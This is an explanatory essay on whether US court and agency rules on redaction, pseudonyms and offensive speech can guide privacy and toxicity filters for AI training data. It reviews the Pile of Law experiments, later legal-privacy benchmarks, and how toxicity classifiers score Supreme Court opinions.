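The rules exempt the files in Social Security appeals and immigration cases from redaction, and instead restrict who can read them online. These files include long agency records full of medical histories or accounts of persecution, and redacting them all would be a huge task. The parties and their lawyers can read the full record remotely. Anyone else can read it at the courthouse, but can remotely see only the docket (the list of filings) and the court's orders and opinions. This preserves some practical obscurity, the privacy that a record keeps because it is hard to find or combine with others.

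The arrangement leaves a gap because the opinions are public and often retell the sensitive facts. The redaction rules apply to people who file documents, not to what judges write. The US Government Publishing Office puts many opinions online, where people can find them through search engines. In 2018 and 2023 memoranda, a Judicial Conference committee suggested that judges use only the first name and last initial of private parties in these cases. Most judges have not done so.

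The Federal Judicial Center checked 17,397 opinions, orders and similar documents from Social Security cases, and 7,456 from immigration cases. In Social Security cases, more than two thirds of the trial court documents and more than 95% of the appeals court documents printed private parties' names in full. In immigration cases, so did over 90% of the documents from civil cases in trial courts and over 95% of those from appeals courts. Only 27 trial courts had a redaction policy for Social Security cases, and nine had one for immigration cases.

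The courts have also tried a program called EasyFix, which replaces the names of the case and parties with "Unavailable" in the catalogue information sent to the Publishing Office. It does not alter the opinion itself, so it would do little to keep names out of a corpus built from the full text. The committee is now reconsidering its advice and has asked for a legal analysis of whether that advice is consistent with the public's right of access.

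Agencies often withhold more about the same people than courts do. A federal regulation, 8 CFR 208.6, generally forbids the government to disclose information about an asylum application to outsiders without the applicant's written consent, because a persecutor might learn of the claim and retaliate against the applicant or relatives at home. Exceptions include officials who work on the claim and courts that hear a related case. When the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, publishes an asylum decision as a precedent, it replaces the applicant's name with initials. If the applicant then goes to a federal appeals court, the regulation does not control what the judges publish, and the opinion will usually include the full name.

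Veterans can lose their anonymity in the same way. The Board of Veterans' Appeals keeps them anonymous, but a veteran who then appeals to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims ordinarily does so under their own name, which appears in the case title.

The Labor Department removes names voluntarily. Its Employees' Compensation Appeals Board, which hears claims from federal workers injured on the job, identifies each worker by initials in its published decisions but describes the injury and the medical evidence in detail. The board's practice shows that an agency can publish usable precedents without naming claimants. The practice is a less authoritative model for developers than a regulation would be, because the department could end it without changing the law.

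US agencies and courts treat asylum seekers' information differently, so a developer has to choose which practice to borrow. The agency regulation is the better choice because it was written for the specific danger that asylum seekers face. The names in court opinions mostly reflect habit, and the courts' own committee has advised judges to print fewer of them.

### How often filers get it wrong

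The Federal Judicial Center has repeatedly searched court filings for Social Security numbers that should not be there. Its search of 3.9 million documents filed during one month of 2013 found 5,437 with at least one such number, according to a 2022 letter from Senator Ron Wyden. Wyden also complained that the courts had sent Congress only three reports on their privacy rules since 2009, although the law requires one every two years.

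The Center published a larger study in April 2024. According to the Judicial Conference, it covered about 4.7 million documents from PACER, the courts' online records system, and found 22,391 unredacted Social Security numbers in 0.10% of them. Press reports put the number of affected documents at 4,524, which matches that rate. That is an average of about five Social Security numbers per document, but a small number of documents held a large share of the total.

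About 22% of these appeared to be exempt, and another 6% belonged to people without lawyers who had given up the protection by filing their own numbers. The remaining 16,000 or so seem to be violations.

At the rate found in the 2024 study, about 1,900 of the roughly two million federal court filings in the Pile of Law would contain at least one full Social Security number. The actual count should be lower, because CourtListener and then the collection's creators searched for such numbers. The mix of cases also differs from that in the Center's sample. But the estimate shows why the second search was worth doing, even on documents that lawyers had already redacted.

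In January 2026 the Center completed studies of two other details. The last column below shows how many unredacted items appeared to break the rules.

| Detail | Documents searched | Share with an unredacted item | Apparent violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security numbers | All federal courts | 0.10% | About 72% |
| Minors' names | Civil cases | At least 0.13% | About half |
| Minors' names | Appeals | At least 0.09% | About half |
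| Home addresses | Criminal cases, trial courts | 2.7% | 63% |
| Home addresses | Criminal cases, appeals | 2.8% | 78% |

A document from a criminal trial court was about 27 times as likely to contain a home address as a document in the larger study was to contain a full Social Security number. This may be partly because addresses come up naturally in accounts of searches and arrests, and because they have no distinctive format that would help a lawyer notice them.

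These rates understate how often filers fail to redact when they should. Most court documents have no reason to contain a Social Security number, so if one in 1,000 documents exposes a number, the error rate among documents that called for redaction must be higher, perhaps much higher. To measure that rate, researchers would need to know how many documents contained a number before redaction, which they can't learn from the public files.

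Knowing where the errors occur is more useful to a developer than knowing the overall rate. About half of the documents with exposed Social Security numbers were financial papers, such as tax records, bank statements and payroll records, that lawyers had attached as supporting material with the numbers already printed on them. In the trial courts, 88% of the numbers appeared in civil cases, and nearly a third of those cases were prisoners' challenges to their detention. A filter could therefore check exhibits more strictly than briefs, or exclude exhibits altogether. It would still keep judges' opinions, which are separate documents and matter most for learning the law.

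### The 2026 amendments

Senator Ron Wyden asked the courts in 2022 to stop printing the last four digits of Social Security numbers, and in 2024 the Justice Department asked them to stop using children's initials. In August 2026 the Judicial Conference published the resulting proposed amendments for comment.

The first change would remove Social Security and other taxpayer numbers completely from public filings in civil and criminal cases. The criminal rules committee concluded that neither prosecutors nor defendants need the last four digits in public documents, and that identity thieves can use them. It left its detailed research on the methods of misuse out of its published papers to avoid showing people how to do it. Its model was the US Tax Court, which already requires complete redaction.

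Employer identification numbers were more controversial. When the courts wrote the current rules, they left these numbers out because they believed employers used them only for taxes. The Justice Department still preferred to leave them out and reported no evidence of fraud involving them. The committee pointed to government audits that found such fraud. One audit counted almost 8,000 confirmed cases of business identity theft between January 2017 and August 2019, in which thieves claimed $384 million in tax refunds. The committee also noted that families who employ domestic workers and people who run small businesses have these numbers, so exposing one can affect an individual's privacy.

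Bankruptcy courts would keep the last four digits of Social Security numbers. In Federal Judicial Center surveys, many bankruptcy specialists opposed removing those digits. So even a rule about numbers with a fixed format can depend on who needs to read the document. An AI developer, however, gains nothing from the bankruptcy exception.

The second change would replace children's initials with pseudonyms in all three kinds of case. The Justice Department explained that people who sexually exploit children sometimes follow federal criminal filings to identify victims, and then contact and harass them. Initials make this easier, especially when a document also names the adults around the child. In the official note to the amendment, the committee prefers gender-neutral pseudonyms where feasible, but it did not require them because prosecutors must sometimes refer to a victim's sex to prove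 an offence.

The amendments leave open what should happen when a child turns 18 during a case. The current rules do not expressly protect people after that age, but judges have often extended the protection by order. The committee thought this practice was working well and invited comments on whether to write it into the rules. Developers would be safer using the person's age at the time of the events, because an old filing will still describe what happened to a child.

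A third change would state expressly that the rules cover exhibits and attachments, where the Center had found most of the exposed numbers. The rules already cover these documents, and the new wording is meant to remind lawyers of that. The change would not affect the exemptions for agency and state court records. A committee on appeals has considered requiring redaction of some exempt material as well, but it postponed its proposal after the Justice Department pointed to the cost of redacting the long collections of documents that accompany an appeal.

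This process supports part of the case for borrowing, because a senator and a government department gave reasons for changing the rules, committees investigated and disagreed in public, and anyone can comment until February 15, 2027. But it is slow. The amendments can take effect on December 1, 2028 at the earliest, more than six years after Wyden's request. Until then, a public filing may still include four digits that the committee believes thieves can use. A developer doesn't have to wait to filter out those digits, because a language model has no legitimate use for them.

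## Can a program learn from court records when to hide a name?

A few lines of code can find and delete Social Security numbers, so a developer can follow the courts' rule on them without studying any court records. Hiding children's names takes more work because a program must first recognise that a person is a child, but after that it can hide the name without any further judgment.

Contextual rules are harder to program because nobody has written most of them in a form a program could follow. A judge deciding whether Maria Keller may sue as Jane Doe considers ten factors with no fixed weights. The asylum regulation, 8 CFR 208.6, is clearer, but people can describe fleeing persecution without using the word "asylum".

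Henderson and colleagues suggested learning such rules from examples. A program could compare the text of cases that print a name with those that hide it, and learn which circumstances go with each result. In 2022 they tried this idea in three small experiments.

### Initials in immigration appeals

The first experiment used precedents from the Board of Immigration Appeals, whose titles show whether the board hid a name. The 2025 precedents listed by OpenJurist, an online law library, include an asylum case titled C-A-R-R- and two cases about criminal convictions titled Baeza-Galindo and De Jesus Platon. The written policy leaves a lot to discretion. According to the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Board of Immigration Appeals (BIA) Decision Repositories* (2025), the agency may use pseudonyms if necessary to protect "vulnerable individuals" or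 to prevent unwarranted intrusions on privacy. The assessment does not define who is vulnerable, so the decisions are the best evidence of what the rule means.

The researchers built their classifier in four steps:

1. They split the decisions into paragraphs.
2. They masked every reference to the applicant, including words such as "respondent", so that the model could not see whether the text used a name or initials.
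3. They labelled each paragraph according to its case title. If the title had the form "Matter of A-B-C-", every paragraph in that decision got the label "pseudonym".
4. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict the label from the masked paragraph, and tested it on paragraphs they had held back.

The model reached an F1 score of about 80%. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's "pseudonym" answers that are right, and recall, the share of true "pseudonym" paragraphs that it finds. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so the score is low if either measure is low. For example, a precision of 90% and a recall of 72% give an F1 of 80%.

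That score is hard to interpret on its own. If two thirds of the paragraphs came from cases that used initials, a program that answered "pseudonym" every time would have 67% precision and 100% recall, so its F1 would also be 80%. The researchers don't report what share of the paragraphs had each label, or how the program compares with a simple keyword rule, such as hiding the name whenever a paragraph mentions asylum or persecution.

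The labels also limit how well a model can score. An asylum decision contains paragraphs about filing deadlines and standards of review that could appear in any immigration case, but they are labeled "pseudonym" because of the decision's title. A wrong prediction on such a paragraph may not reflect any failure to learn about privacy.

A second test gives better evidence that the model had learned something relevant. The researchers took short professional biographies from another dataset, removed the names and pronouns, and added an opening sentence saying that the person was a refugee or asylum seeker, had experienced torture, had committed a non-violent crime, or had committed a violent one. They measured how much the added sentence changed the model's estimate that the text needed a pseudonym. Sentences about asylum or torture were more likely to trigger a pseudonym than sentences about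 crimes. This matches the federal regulation, which protects asylum information but allows disclosure in connection with criminal proceedings.

The biographies had nothing to do with immigration, so the model had applied some of what it learned to a different kind of text. However, the added sentences stated the sensitive fact outright, so a local news story about a family that left its country after threats from a gang would be a harder test.

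### The words behind the prediction

The researchers also looked for the words that best predicted a pseudonym. The board's use of initials had changed over the years, so a word might predict them only because it was common when the board used them more. To correct for this, the researchers first predicted the label from the year of the decision, then looked for words that improved the prediction. They took the 100 strongest terms, dropped those that appeared in only one case, and read the rest in context.

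Most of the terms related to asylum, mental competency (whether a person can take part in the proceedings), immigration status, or signs of a criminal case. Some made sense only in context. "Money" came from accounts of extortion in the applicant's home country, and "promised" from accounts of people who had agreed to join a gang to save their lives and then fled. "Building" and "occupied" came from descriptions of burglary.

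The burglary words don't fit the result of the biography test, in which crimes made a pseudonym less likely. This may be because some asylum seekers have convictions, so words about crime appear in decisions that use initials for another reason. The list also contained many general legal terms with no obvious connection to privacy. The researchers took these as a sign that other differences between the cases were still affecting the results, and called for more research on the method.

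A filter that relied on such words could make mistakes on web pages, where "money" and "building" seldom have anything to do with persecution. DistilBERT reads whole paragraphs rather than just looking for these words, so it may do better than the list suggests. But the list shows how easily a program can learn the wrong clues from a small collection.

The collection was small because the board publishes few precedents. The Pile of Law contains 2,229 immigration decisions, and new precedents are added slowly. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *BIA and AG Precedent Decisions Since 2025*, which also counts precedents from the Attorney General, had reached number 186 in 2026. Officials generally choose precedents that settle a legal question, so the collection is not a random sample of immigration cases.

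The agency also posts redacted copies of its unpublished decisions under a 2022 court settlement. These could supply more text, but a program couldn't learn from their use of initials which cases are sensitive, because the U.S. Department of Justice tells lawyers to cite every unpublished immigration decision by the person's initials, whatever the case is about.

### "Jane Doe" against 100 other names

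In the second experiment, the researchers tested whether a model trained on a lot of legal text would learn when courts use pseudonyms, without being trained specifically to do so. They compared a standard version of BERT, an older Google language model that predicts missing words, with PoL-BERT, a model of similar size that they had trained from scratch on about 30GB of the Pile of Law.

The researchers collected about 500 paragraphs from US court opinions in which a party appeared as "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe". They made 100 alternative versions of each, replacing the pseudonym with a randomly drawn name. Names that were more common in the 1990 census were more likely to be drawn. In Maria Keller's fictional case, a model would compare "Jane Doe sues Northfield Storage" with "Susan Miller sues Northfield Storage" and 99 other versions.

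A program scored each version by hiding one token at a time, recording the probability the model gave to the hidden token, and adding up the logarithms of those probabilities. A higher score means the text is more likely under the model. The difference between the scores for the "Jane Doe" version and a version with an ordinary name measures how much more likely the pseudonym is in that text.

The difference was about three points larger for PoL-BERT than for standard BERT. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, three points correspond to a factor of about 20. The researchers repeated the test on the biographies, where no pseudonym belonged, and PoL-BERT leaned slightly towards "Jane Doe" there too. Its advantage on the court paragraphs remained after they allowed for this.

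The Pile of Law paper concludes that training on its dataset makes a model more likely to encode appropriate norms about pseudonyms. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the comparison text was not legal. "Jane Doe" is common in court opinions and rare in biographies, so PoL-BERT may have learned only that the phrase belongs in legal writing. A better comparison would use court opinions that print the plaintiff's real name. If the model gave "Jane Doe" a higher probability than a real name in a sexual assault case but not in a lease dispute, it would have learned something about when courts hide names.

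### Doctors' names at two agencies

In the third experiment, the researchers used an existing program for removing medical identifiers instead of training a model. They ran it on all the decisions they had from the Board of Veterans' Appeals and the Labor Department's appeals board for injured federal workers. The program follows HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, which covers organizations such as hospitals and health insurers but not these two boards.

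| What the program flagged | Veterans' decisions | Labor Department decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical facility names | 96% | 100% |
| Physicians' names | 0.36% | About 26% |

The program also flagged dates in 99% of the decisions. Virtually every decision contained something identifying under HIPAA, even though both boards keep claimants' names out of what they publish. Applying the program to the corpus would therefore alter almost every document, mostly by removing details that the agencies had chosen to print.

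The researchers suggest that the difference in physicians' names reflects the public interest in holding doctors to account. They write that fraud by physicians is more common in workers' compensation, whereas the veterans' board relies on doctors from the government's own veterans' health system. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. House style could produce the same pattern if one board's writers refer to "the examiner" and the other's give a name. The counts come from the program itself, so any names it missed would affect them.

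The experiment shows that two agencies with similar cases can treat the same detail very differently. A model trained on both would learn that naming doctors is sometimes acceptable, but it could not distinguish names included for accountability from names included out of habit.

### A learned rule copies past practice

A model trained on past decisions treats each one as correct. If an agency printed a name by mistake, or hid one because a busy official copied an earlier decision, the model learns from that too. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) write in *eoir_privacy*, their description of the immigration dataset, that the dataset "encodes biases of the courts", and they suggest looking beyond it for contextual privacy rules.

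The choice of records affects which names a model learns to hide. For example, a model trained on the Board of Immigration Appeals' precedents would tend to hide asylum seekers' names, while one trained on the federal appeals courts' opinions would tend to print them. The developer has to decide which practice is right before choosing the data, because the training method doesn't determine that.

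A learned rule is also slow to change. If the federal courts adopt their proposed amendments on children's names in 2028, a developer could rewrite a coded rule the same day. A model that learns from court filings would need retraining, and for years most of its examples would still show the old practice.

Learning from court decisions has an advantage where the written rule is vague. No statute lists all the ways someone can be vulnerable, and a program that has seen many decisions may recognise a kind of vulnerability its developer would not have thought of. Mental competency, for example, was a separate group in the word list, but the paper's summary of the disclosure regulations does not mention it. The method may therefore be most useful for finding out what courts do, so people can decide whether to adopt the rule courts follow.

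The forum post *Pile of Law and Law-Following AI*, whose author hopes to build AI systems that obey the law, called the experiments encouraging but "a very weak form of legal rule-learning". That description is fair, because the models learned patterns in legal text and nothing in their design made them identify a rule or apply it to facts.

### Why 80% is not enough for a web corpus

Immigration precedents contain many cases that call for a pseudonym. Ordinary web text probably contains far fewer, which makes a classifier much less useful there even if its accuracy stays the same. As a hypothetical example, suppose a classifier has 80% precision and 80% recall on a test set in which half the paragraphs need protection, and a developer applies it to web text in which only one paragraph in 1,000 does.

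| Per 1,000 paragraphs | Balanced test set | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs that need protection | 500 | 1 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 0.8 |
| Harmless paragraphs | 500 | 999 |
| Of these, flagged | 100 | About 200 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | About 0.4% |

On the balanced set, the classifier wrongly flags 100 of 500 harmless paragraphs. It makes this error at the same rate on web text, where almost every paragraph is harmless, so a developer who acted on the flags would alter about a fifth of the corpus. The developer would also still miss one in five sensitive paragraphs.

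For half of its flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 1,250 harmless paragraphs, a rate 250 times lower than in the example. A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more of the people the filter is supposed to protect.

Screening the text first would help. A program that needs little compute could pick out passages that name a private person and mention a court case, an illness or a crime. If one in 20 of those passages needed protection, about 17% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. That is still low, but a slower and more accurate model could check the flagged passages.

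The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the filter does next. Deleting the whole paragraph loses more information than replacing the name with an invented one. But replacement also does damage if the name belongs to a public figure such as Earl Warren, because the text then attributes his actions to an invented person.

### Giving the model the written rule

Later researchers have mostly taken the more direct approach of giving a language model the text of a privacy law, or examples written from it, and asking whether a disclosure is lawful. Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with HIPAA's Privacy Rule in *GoldCoin*. They used GPT-4 to sort the rule's clauses into 269 that permit a disclosure and 40 that forbid one. GPT-4 then invented a case for each clause, specifying who sent the information, who received it, whom it was about and the conditions under which it was sent. These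 elements come from contextual integrity, a theory that judges privacy by whether a flow of information suits its setting.

The researchers trained four open models on the 309 invented cases and 309 real cases to which HIPAA did not apply. They then tested the models on summaries of real US court cases, 107 that involved HIPAA and 107 that did not. The models had to decide whether HIPAA applied and, if it did, whether it permitted the disclosure.

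| Model | Does HIPAA apply? Accuracy before and after training | Is the disclosure lawful? Macro F1 before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 55.6%, 68.2% | 40.8%, 58.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 72.9%, 94.4% | 47.1%, 59.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 89.3%, 97.7% | 49.0%, 67.0% |
| Llama2-13B | 91.1%, 99.5% | 56.7%, 64.8% |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "permitted" and "forbidden", so a model can't score well by ignoring the rarer answer. This matters because most of the disclosures in the test were permitted. In a later benchmark that reused these cases, 86 were permitted and 19 forbidden, so a program that always answered "permitted" would be right about 82% of the time. None of the four trained models reached that accuracy on the second question, but all of them had a much higher macro F1 than such a program would.

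Three of the four models were highly reliable at judging whether the law applied, but all four were still unreliable at judging whether someone had broken it. They also named the correct clause in at most 53% of cases, so some of their right answers were probably based on the wrong rule. Training them on the text of the law without any cases lowered the macro F1 of three of the four models on whether someone had broken the law, so they seem to have needed worked examples.

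*PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 6,351 cases under HIPAA, the GDPR and the EU's AI Act, and added a small set of US cases from the American Civil Liberties Union. Models had to say whether the law permitted the conduct, prohibited it or did not apply. Given only a plain question, DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model from early 2025, was right in 89% of HIPAA cases, 91% of GDPR cases and 73% of AI Act cases.

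The GDPR score is less impressive than it looks, because about 78% of the GDPR examples were violations and a model could recognize many of the others by their style alone. All the real GDPR cases in the collection were violations, whereas the examples of lawful conduct included companies' privacy policies.

The most useful finding is that accuracy improved consistently when the researchers gave the models the correct legal provisions and a breakdown of who was sharing what with whom. When a search program had to find the provisions, the results were mixed. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the search raised accuracy on HIPAA from 78% to 88% but lowered it on the GDPR from 85% to 77%. Li and colleagues attribute such drops to searches that returned irrelevant rules, because a case names a particular hospital or shop while the law uses general terms such as "controller".

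This problem would be smaller for a developer who borrowed the courts' disclosure rules, because the full list is short enough to include in every prompt, with no search. Today's models are also much stronger than the ones in these studies, so a developer could probably get better scores now.

But HIPAA and the GDPR govern different decisions from the one a developer faces. HIPAA covers whether a particular hospital or insurer may pass a patient's details to a particular recipient. In a web corpus, the text is already public, its original source may be unknown, and the recipient could be anyone who uses the model. HIPAA doesn't apply to most web pages, so it doesn't help a developer decide whether to keep a name.

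### A contextual rule written as a formula

*Guardian Agent* (Yang, Lihinikaduarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks text against the receiving website's privacy policy, rather than a statute, before the text leaves a person's web browser. A model estimates how likely sending the text is to conflict with the policy. The program multiplies this estimate by fixed factors for the data's sensitivity, the recipient, the purpose, whether the user started the action, and how clear the policy is. It then sends the text unchanged, rewrites it or blocks it, depending on the result.

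The researchers tested the formula on the same 200 texts in different circumstances, keeping the estimated likelihood of a conflict constant. The program allowed all 200 when the user pasted them into a site that needed them to provide a service. It rewrote 98% when the texts went to an analytics provider, and blocked 99.5% when an advertising network would receive them for profiling.

The researchers coded this contextual rule directly, so the line between rules that a developer can code and rules that a program must learn is less firm than it first appears. Anyone can inspect and dispute the factors, but the researchers chose them, drawing on regulations and earlier studies. A developer could also write the ten pseudonym factors as a formula, but would have to invent the weights, which courts have declined to set.

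The program has five levels of rewriting, from masking a few words to rephrasing the whole text. After each attempt, a second model guesses the hidden details, and the program moves to a stronger level only if a confident guess shares words with the original. On judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, the program removed 94.5% of the details marked as sensitive in the benchmark and scored 0.696 out of 1 for how much of the wording survived. Presidio, the software used for the Pile of Law and Common Corpus, removed 70%.

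These scores measure how thoroughly the program hides the marked details, not whether it would agree with a court about which people to protect. Yang and colleagues write that the risk formula is not a tool for establishing legal compliance. The program also took about five seconds per text, while Presidio took 14 milliseconds. At that speed, a single machine would need more than 80 years to process the 517 million documents in Common Corpus once.

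### No test on general web text

Nobody appears to have published a test of a court-trained privacy filter on general web text. Henderson and colleagues came closest with their altered biographies, but they write that their filters would probably need more work before use on very different material. They released the immigration dataset to help others build filters for "crawled language data", but none of the four open corpora from 2025 uses such a filter. The later studies tested their models on court cases, privacy policies, invented scenarios, and collections of posts and records.

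A proper test would be expensive, mainly because sensitive paragraphs are rare. If one paragraph in 1,000 needed protection, researchers would have to search about 100,000 to find 100 examples. People who know the disclosure rules would have to label the paragraphs, and they would sometimes disagree, as judges do. Researchers could compare a model trained on court records with a simple keyword rule and with a current language model given the written rules. The comparison with the keyword rule is the important one, because that rule costs almost nothing to run and nobody has yet shown that a model trained on court records does better.

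## Can the rules on legal speech tell a filter what is toxic?

Developers also filter out insults, slurs and threats, and Henderson and colleagues proposed basing this filtering on legal standards too. Privacy rules require people to remove specific details from documents, whereas rules on offensive speech mostly govern how judges and lawyers behave. The speech rules affect court records indirectly, because people who could face discipline for abusive language seldom put it in writing.

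### What judges and lawyers may not say

Each US state sets its own conduct rules, usually based on models published by the American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation. Rule 2.3 of its Model Code of Judicial Conduct forbids judges to show bias or prejudice in their work and requires them to hold the lawyers before them to the same standard. The official comments list slurs, epithets and demeaning nicknames as examples of such bias. But the rule lets judges and lawyers refer to race, sex and similar characteristics when these are relevant to the case.

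English courts of equity, which dealt with matters such as trusts and injunctions, used to strike "scandalous" passages from the parties' papers. The practice survives in Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 12(f), which lets a judge strike "redundant, immaterial, impertinent, or scandalous matter" from a pleading, such as a complaint. The equity courts did not treat a relevant statement as scandalous, however much it hurt someone's reputation, and judges today still seldom strike an allegation that bears on the dispute.

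The table applies these rules to four invented passages from Maria Keller's case against Northfield Storage.

| Passage | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield's lawyer calls Keller an ethnic slur in a brief | The judge disciplines the lawyer and may strike the passage | It is abuse |
| Keller's complaint quotes a slur that her supervisor shouted at her | It stays | It is evidence |
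| The complaint says that Northfield's owner once had an affair with a neighbour | The judge may strike it | It is embarrassing and irrelevant, though it contains no rude word |
| Northfield's lawyer hints that a woman who works late with a man expects his attention | It often stays | It relies on a stereotype, but lawyers often get away with this |

The two passages with slurs show a rule a filter could borrow, which is to remove abusive use and keep mention. A person uses a slur by applying it to someone, and mentions it by reporting that somebody said it or discussing the word. Henderson and colleagues advise developers who want to match the courts to remove intentional uses of derogatory terms. A word list can't distinguish use from mention, because the same word appears in the lawyer's insult and in Keller's evidence.

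Using a slur is not always abusive. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court sided with The Slants, an Asian American rock band that had chosen its name to reclaim a slur and wanted to register the name as a trademark. A filter therefore has to work out whether the speaker is attacking someone, and it can't do that from quotation marks alone.

The courts' standard is also low. Some researchers count only intentional insults as toxic, while others include any profanity, or subtle prejudice such as asking someone "But where are you from, originally?" The conduct rules are closest to the narrow definition. They do not bind members of Congress, whose hearings are in the Pile of Law, and they did not exist when nineteenth-century judges were writing. Henderson and colleagues expect slurs in recent court documents to be mostly quotations, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to complain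 about abuse. This is plausible, but they did not check it with a count.

### Should a court print the whole word?

Judges commonly spell out slurs and profanity from the evidence, and lawyers disagree about whether they should. The law professors Randall Kennedy and Eugene Volokh defended the practice in a 2021 article, *The New Taboo*. They argue that law depends on accurate quotation, and that quoting a slur is different from insulting someone with it.

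Critics reply that the n-word can hurt a reader whatever the writer's purpose, and that a judge can usually make the point without spelling it out. In *Ayissi-Etoh v. Fannie Mae* (2013), for example, Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, used the abbreviation when he wrote that a supervisor who calls an employee "the n-word" creates a racially hostile workplace by that act alone.

That works because every American reader knows which word he meant. The same approach would have been harder in *Ash v. Tyson Foods* (2006), where two Black employees said that a manager had called them "boy". The Supreme Court held that the word could be evidence of racial bias by itself, depending on factors such as tone of voice and local custom. An opinion that referred only to "a demeaning term" would have hidden the question the justices were deciding, and no sensible word list would include "boy".

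Zachary Greenberg, a lawyer who gives talks on free speech, sued over a Pennsylvania conduct rule against harassment and discrimination by lawyers because he feared discipline for reading slurs aloud from court opinions. In *Greenberg v. Lehocky* (2023), an appeals court dismissed the case after concluding that the rule did not generally prohibit quoting offensive words.

A developer could compromise by keeping the opinion and masking the slur. The model could still learn the law from it, though it might become worse at recognising the word elsewhere. Henderson and colleagues had a more technical reason for going beyond the courts' standard. Some widely used models in 2022 read at most 512 tokens at a time, so a long quotation could fill the whole passage, without the words that showed it was a quotation. Current models read far longer passages, so this reason is now weaker.

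### Three Supreme Court decisions and four classifiers

To test whether existing filters could follow the courts' rule, Henderson and colleagues ran four toxicity classifiers on sentences from US Supreme Court opinions. Two, profanity-check and Detoxify, are open source. Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. The fourth came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, some hateful and some harmless. Each classifier gives a score from 0 to 1.

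| Decision | What the sentence says | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969) | Members of the majority do not need protecting from discrimination | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) | A white person who marries a "colored person" commits a crime (quoting a state law) | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) | A free Black person descended from enslaved Africans is not a citizen | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

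If a developer uses the ToxiGen classifier to drop any document with a sentence that scores above 0.8, the filter deletes *Hunter*, in which the court struck down a measure that made it harder for the city of Akron to pass fair housing laws. It also deletes *Loving*, which quoted Virginia's ban on interracial marriage in order to strike it down. It keeps *Dred Scott*, which the researchers call the most notoriously racist decision in US history.

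Changing the cut-off doesn't help, because all four classifiers give the *Loving* sentence a higher toxicity score than the *Dred Scott* sentence. Any cut-off that removes *Dred Scott* also removes *Loving*. A developer would do best to keep all three. Courts have never deleted *Dred Scott* from the law reports, and a model trained on no text about it would struggle to explain why the country adopted the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of citizenship.

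Three sentences can illustrate a problem but can't show how common it is. For that, the researchers measured how often the classifiers agreed across the court's history, using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of sentences on which two classifiers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two classifiers each flag five sentences out of 100, and only one sentence is on both lists. They agree on 92% of the sentences, but would agree on 90.5% by chance. Kappa is therefore only about 0.16, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

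Agreement between profanity-check and Perspective, measured by kappa, was very low in the oldest cases and rose over time, probably in part because nineteenth-century legal prose is very different from the online comments used to train such classifiers. Age can't be the only factor, because the share of sentences in civil rights cases that the classifiers labeled toxic rose sharply between 1950 and 1970, when the court was dismantling legal segregation. Henderson and colleagues suggest that many of these opinions quoted racist laws before striking them down.

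Stanford HAI warned that current filters could remove important parts of *Brown v. Board of Education*. That depends on the cut-off score. The researchers ranked the sentences in each opinion by toxicity and looked at the one with only 2.5% of sentences above it. In *Brown*, Perspective scored that sentence 0.535, so a filter would catch it at a cut-off of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

### Longer passages get lower scores

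The researchers then took the 5,000 sentences that the ToxiGen classifier rated most toxic and added to each one the two sentences before it and the two after it. The average score fell by 55 to 57 percentage points.

A lower score for a longer passage can be correct, since the surrounding text may show that a judge is quoting someone. But in some of the examples, harmless text seems to have diluted the offensive sentence. In his dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), Justice John Marshall Harlan argued against segregated railway carriages, but he also described the Chinese as a race so different that the country refused them citizenship. The offensive sentence scored 0.78 and the longer passage 0.03, although Harlan was speaking for himself. The score for a passage from *Loving* that quoted the marriage law fell only from 0.82 to 0.40. With the surrounding text included, the classifier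 therefore rated the quotation as worse than Harlan's own insult, which is the reverse of the courts' rule.

The result therefore depends on how the developer divides the text. Scoring single sentences risks filtering out the civil rights cases, while scoring long passages lets real abuse through. A judge applying the conduct rules doesn't have this problem, because an insult in a brief is equally improper wherever it appears.

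### Telling use from mention

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues later tested the distinction directly in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024). They paired hateful statements with counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge such statements and often repeat their words. A good classifier would flag every hateful statement and none of the replies.

| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged as hate speech | Hateful statements missed |
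|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

The samples were small, with margins of error of roughly five to ten points, but the language models clearly did better than ToxiGen. The team also asked the models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech. Across hate speech and misinformation together, it wrongly flagged 16% of the replies where it made that mistake and 5% of the others. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, so they probably make fewer of these errors.

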